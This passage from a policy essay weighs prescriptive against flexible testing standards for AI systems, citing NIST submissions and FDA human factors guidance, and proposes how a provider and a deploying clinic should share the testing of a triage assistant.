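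The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wants the most prescriptive approach. It asks NIST to mandate bias tests, include civil rights impact assessments and promote independent audits. Without accountability, it warns, testing could become "simply a checkbox exercise". Supporters of flexibility can reply that mandatory tests may also become a checkbox exercise if providers run the listed tests and look no further. Although a voluntary standard cannot compel anyone by itself, a regulator or large buyer can require compliance with it, and an auditor can check whether a provider tested its product for the groups it affects. The case for requiring such a test is stronger when a bad decision would have more serious consequences.

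There is little evidence about which side is right. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) finds no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards achieve goals such as innovation and trust. A regulator could gather evidence by introducing a detailed requirement in some sectors before others and comparing the results.

FDA's approach to devices shows that a standard can be specific without being rigid. The agency sets out a fixed sequence of questions, with examples, but leaves the final decision on whether to submit a new user study to judgement. That judgement depends on the interface's history and complexity and on how well existing safeguards work. The drawback is uncertainty, and Lenz (2026), in a law firm's analysis titled *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, expects companies and the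 agency to disagree over some cases. Companies can at least ask FDA before they submit, and providers of AI systems would need a similar arrangement.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The provider and the deployer each know only part of what a test has to cover. The provider can change the product and spread the cost of testing over many customers, but the provider of a triage assistant does not control how long a clinic's receptionist has for each caller. Giving the whole duty to the clinic would be worse than giving it to the provider, because a clinic with two doctors and a receptionist cannot run a trial with hundreds of people, or retrain the model if it finds a fault.

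The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asks for clear lines of responsibility for both. This is better than a vague shared duty, which lets each wait for the other to act. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some risks can be tested meaningfully only in the finished application, so a developer's tests of the model alone cannot show whether a clinic's use is safe.

A workable rule is that each party tests what it controls and shares what the other needs to know. The provider would test the assistant with receptionists in several typical clinics, publish the test conditions and give notice of updates. The clinic would compare those conditions with its own. If the provider had tested with five minutes per caller and the clinic allowed one, the clinic would either add time or ask for evidence that one minute was enough. The clinic would also report mistakes so the provider could check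 whether other clinics had the same problem.

Whoever makes a change would normally pay for the new test. If the provider updates the model, it should test the new version in a few clinics instead of leaving 100 clinics to repeat the same work. If a hospital starts using the assistant to decide which patients get a bed, it has created a new use and should show that this use is safe. The hospital may need the provider's help, which would be easier to give if the model's origin, training data, architecture and components were documented, as TechNet recommends.

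This division fails when either side withholds information. If the provider changes its model without notice, the clinic is relying on a result that no longer applies, so the contract should require notice and let the clinic keep the old version until it has checked the new one. When a member of the public uses a chatbot at home, there is no deployer to share the work, so the provider has to test the whole interaction, including what the user does after reading the reply.
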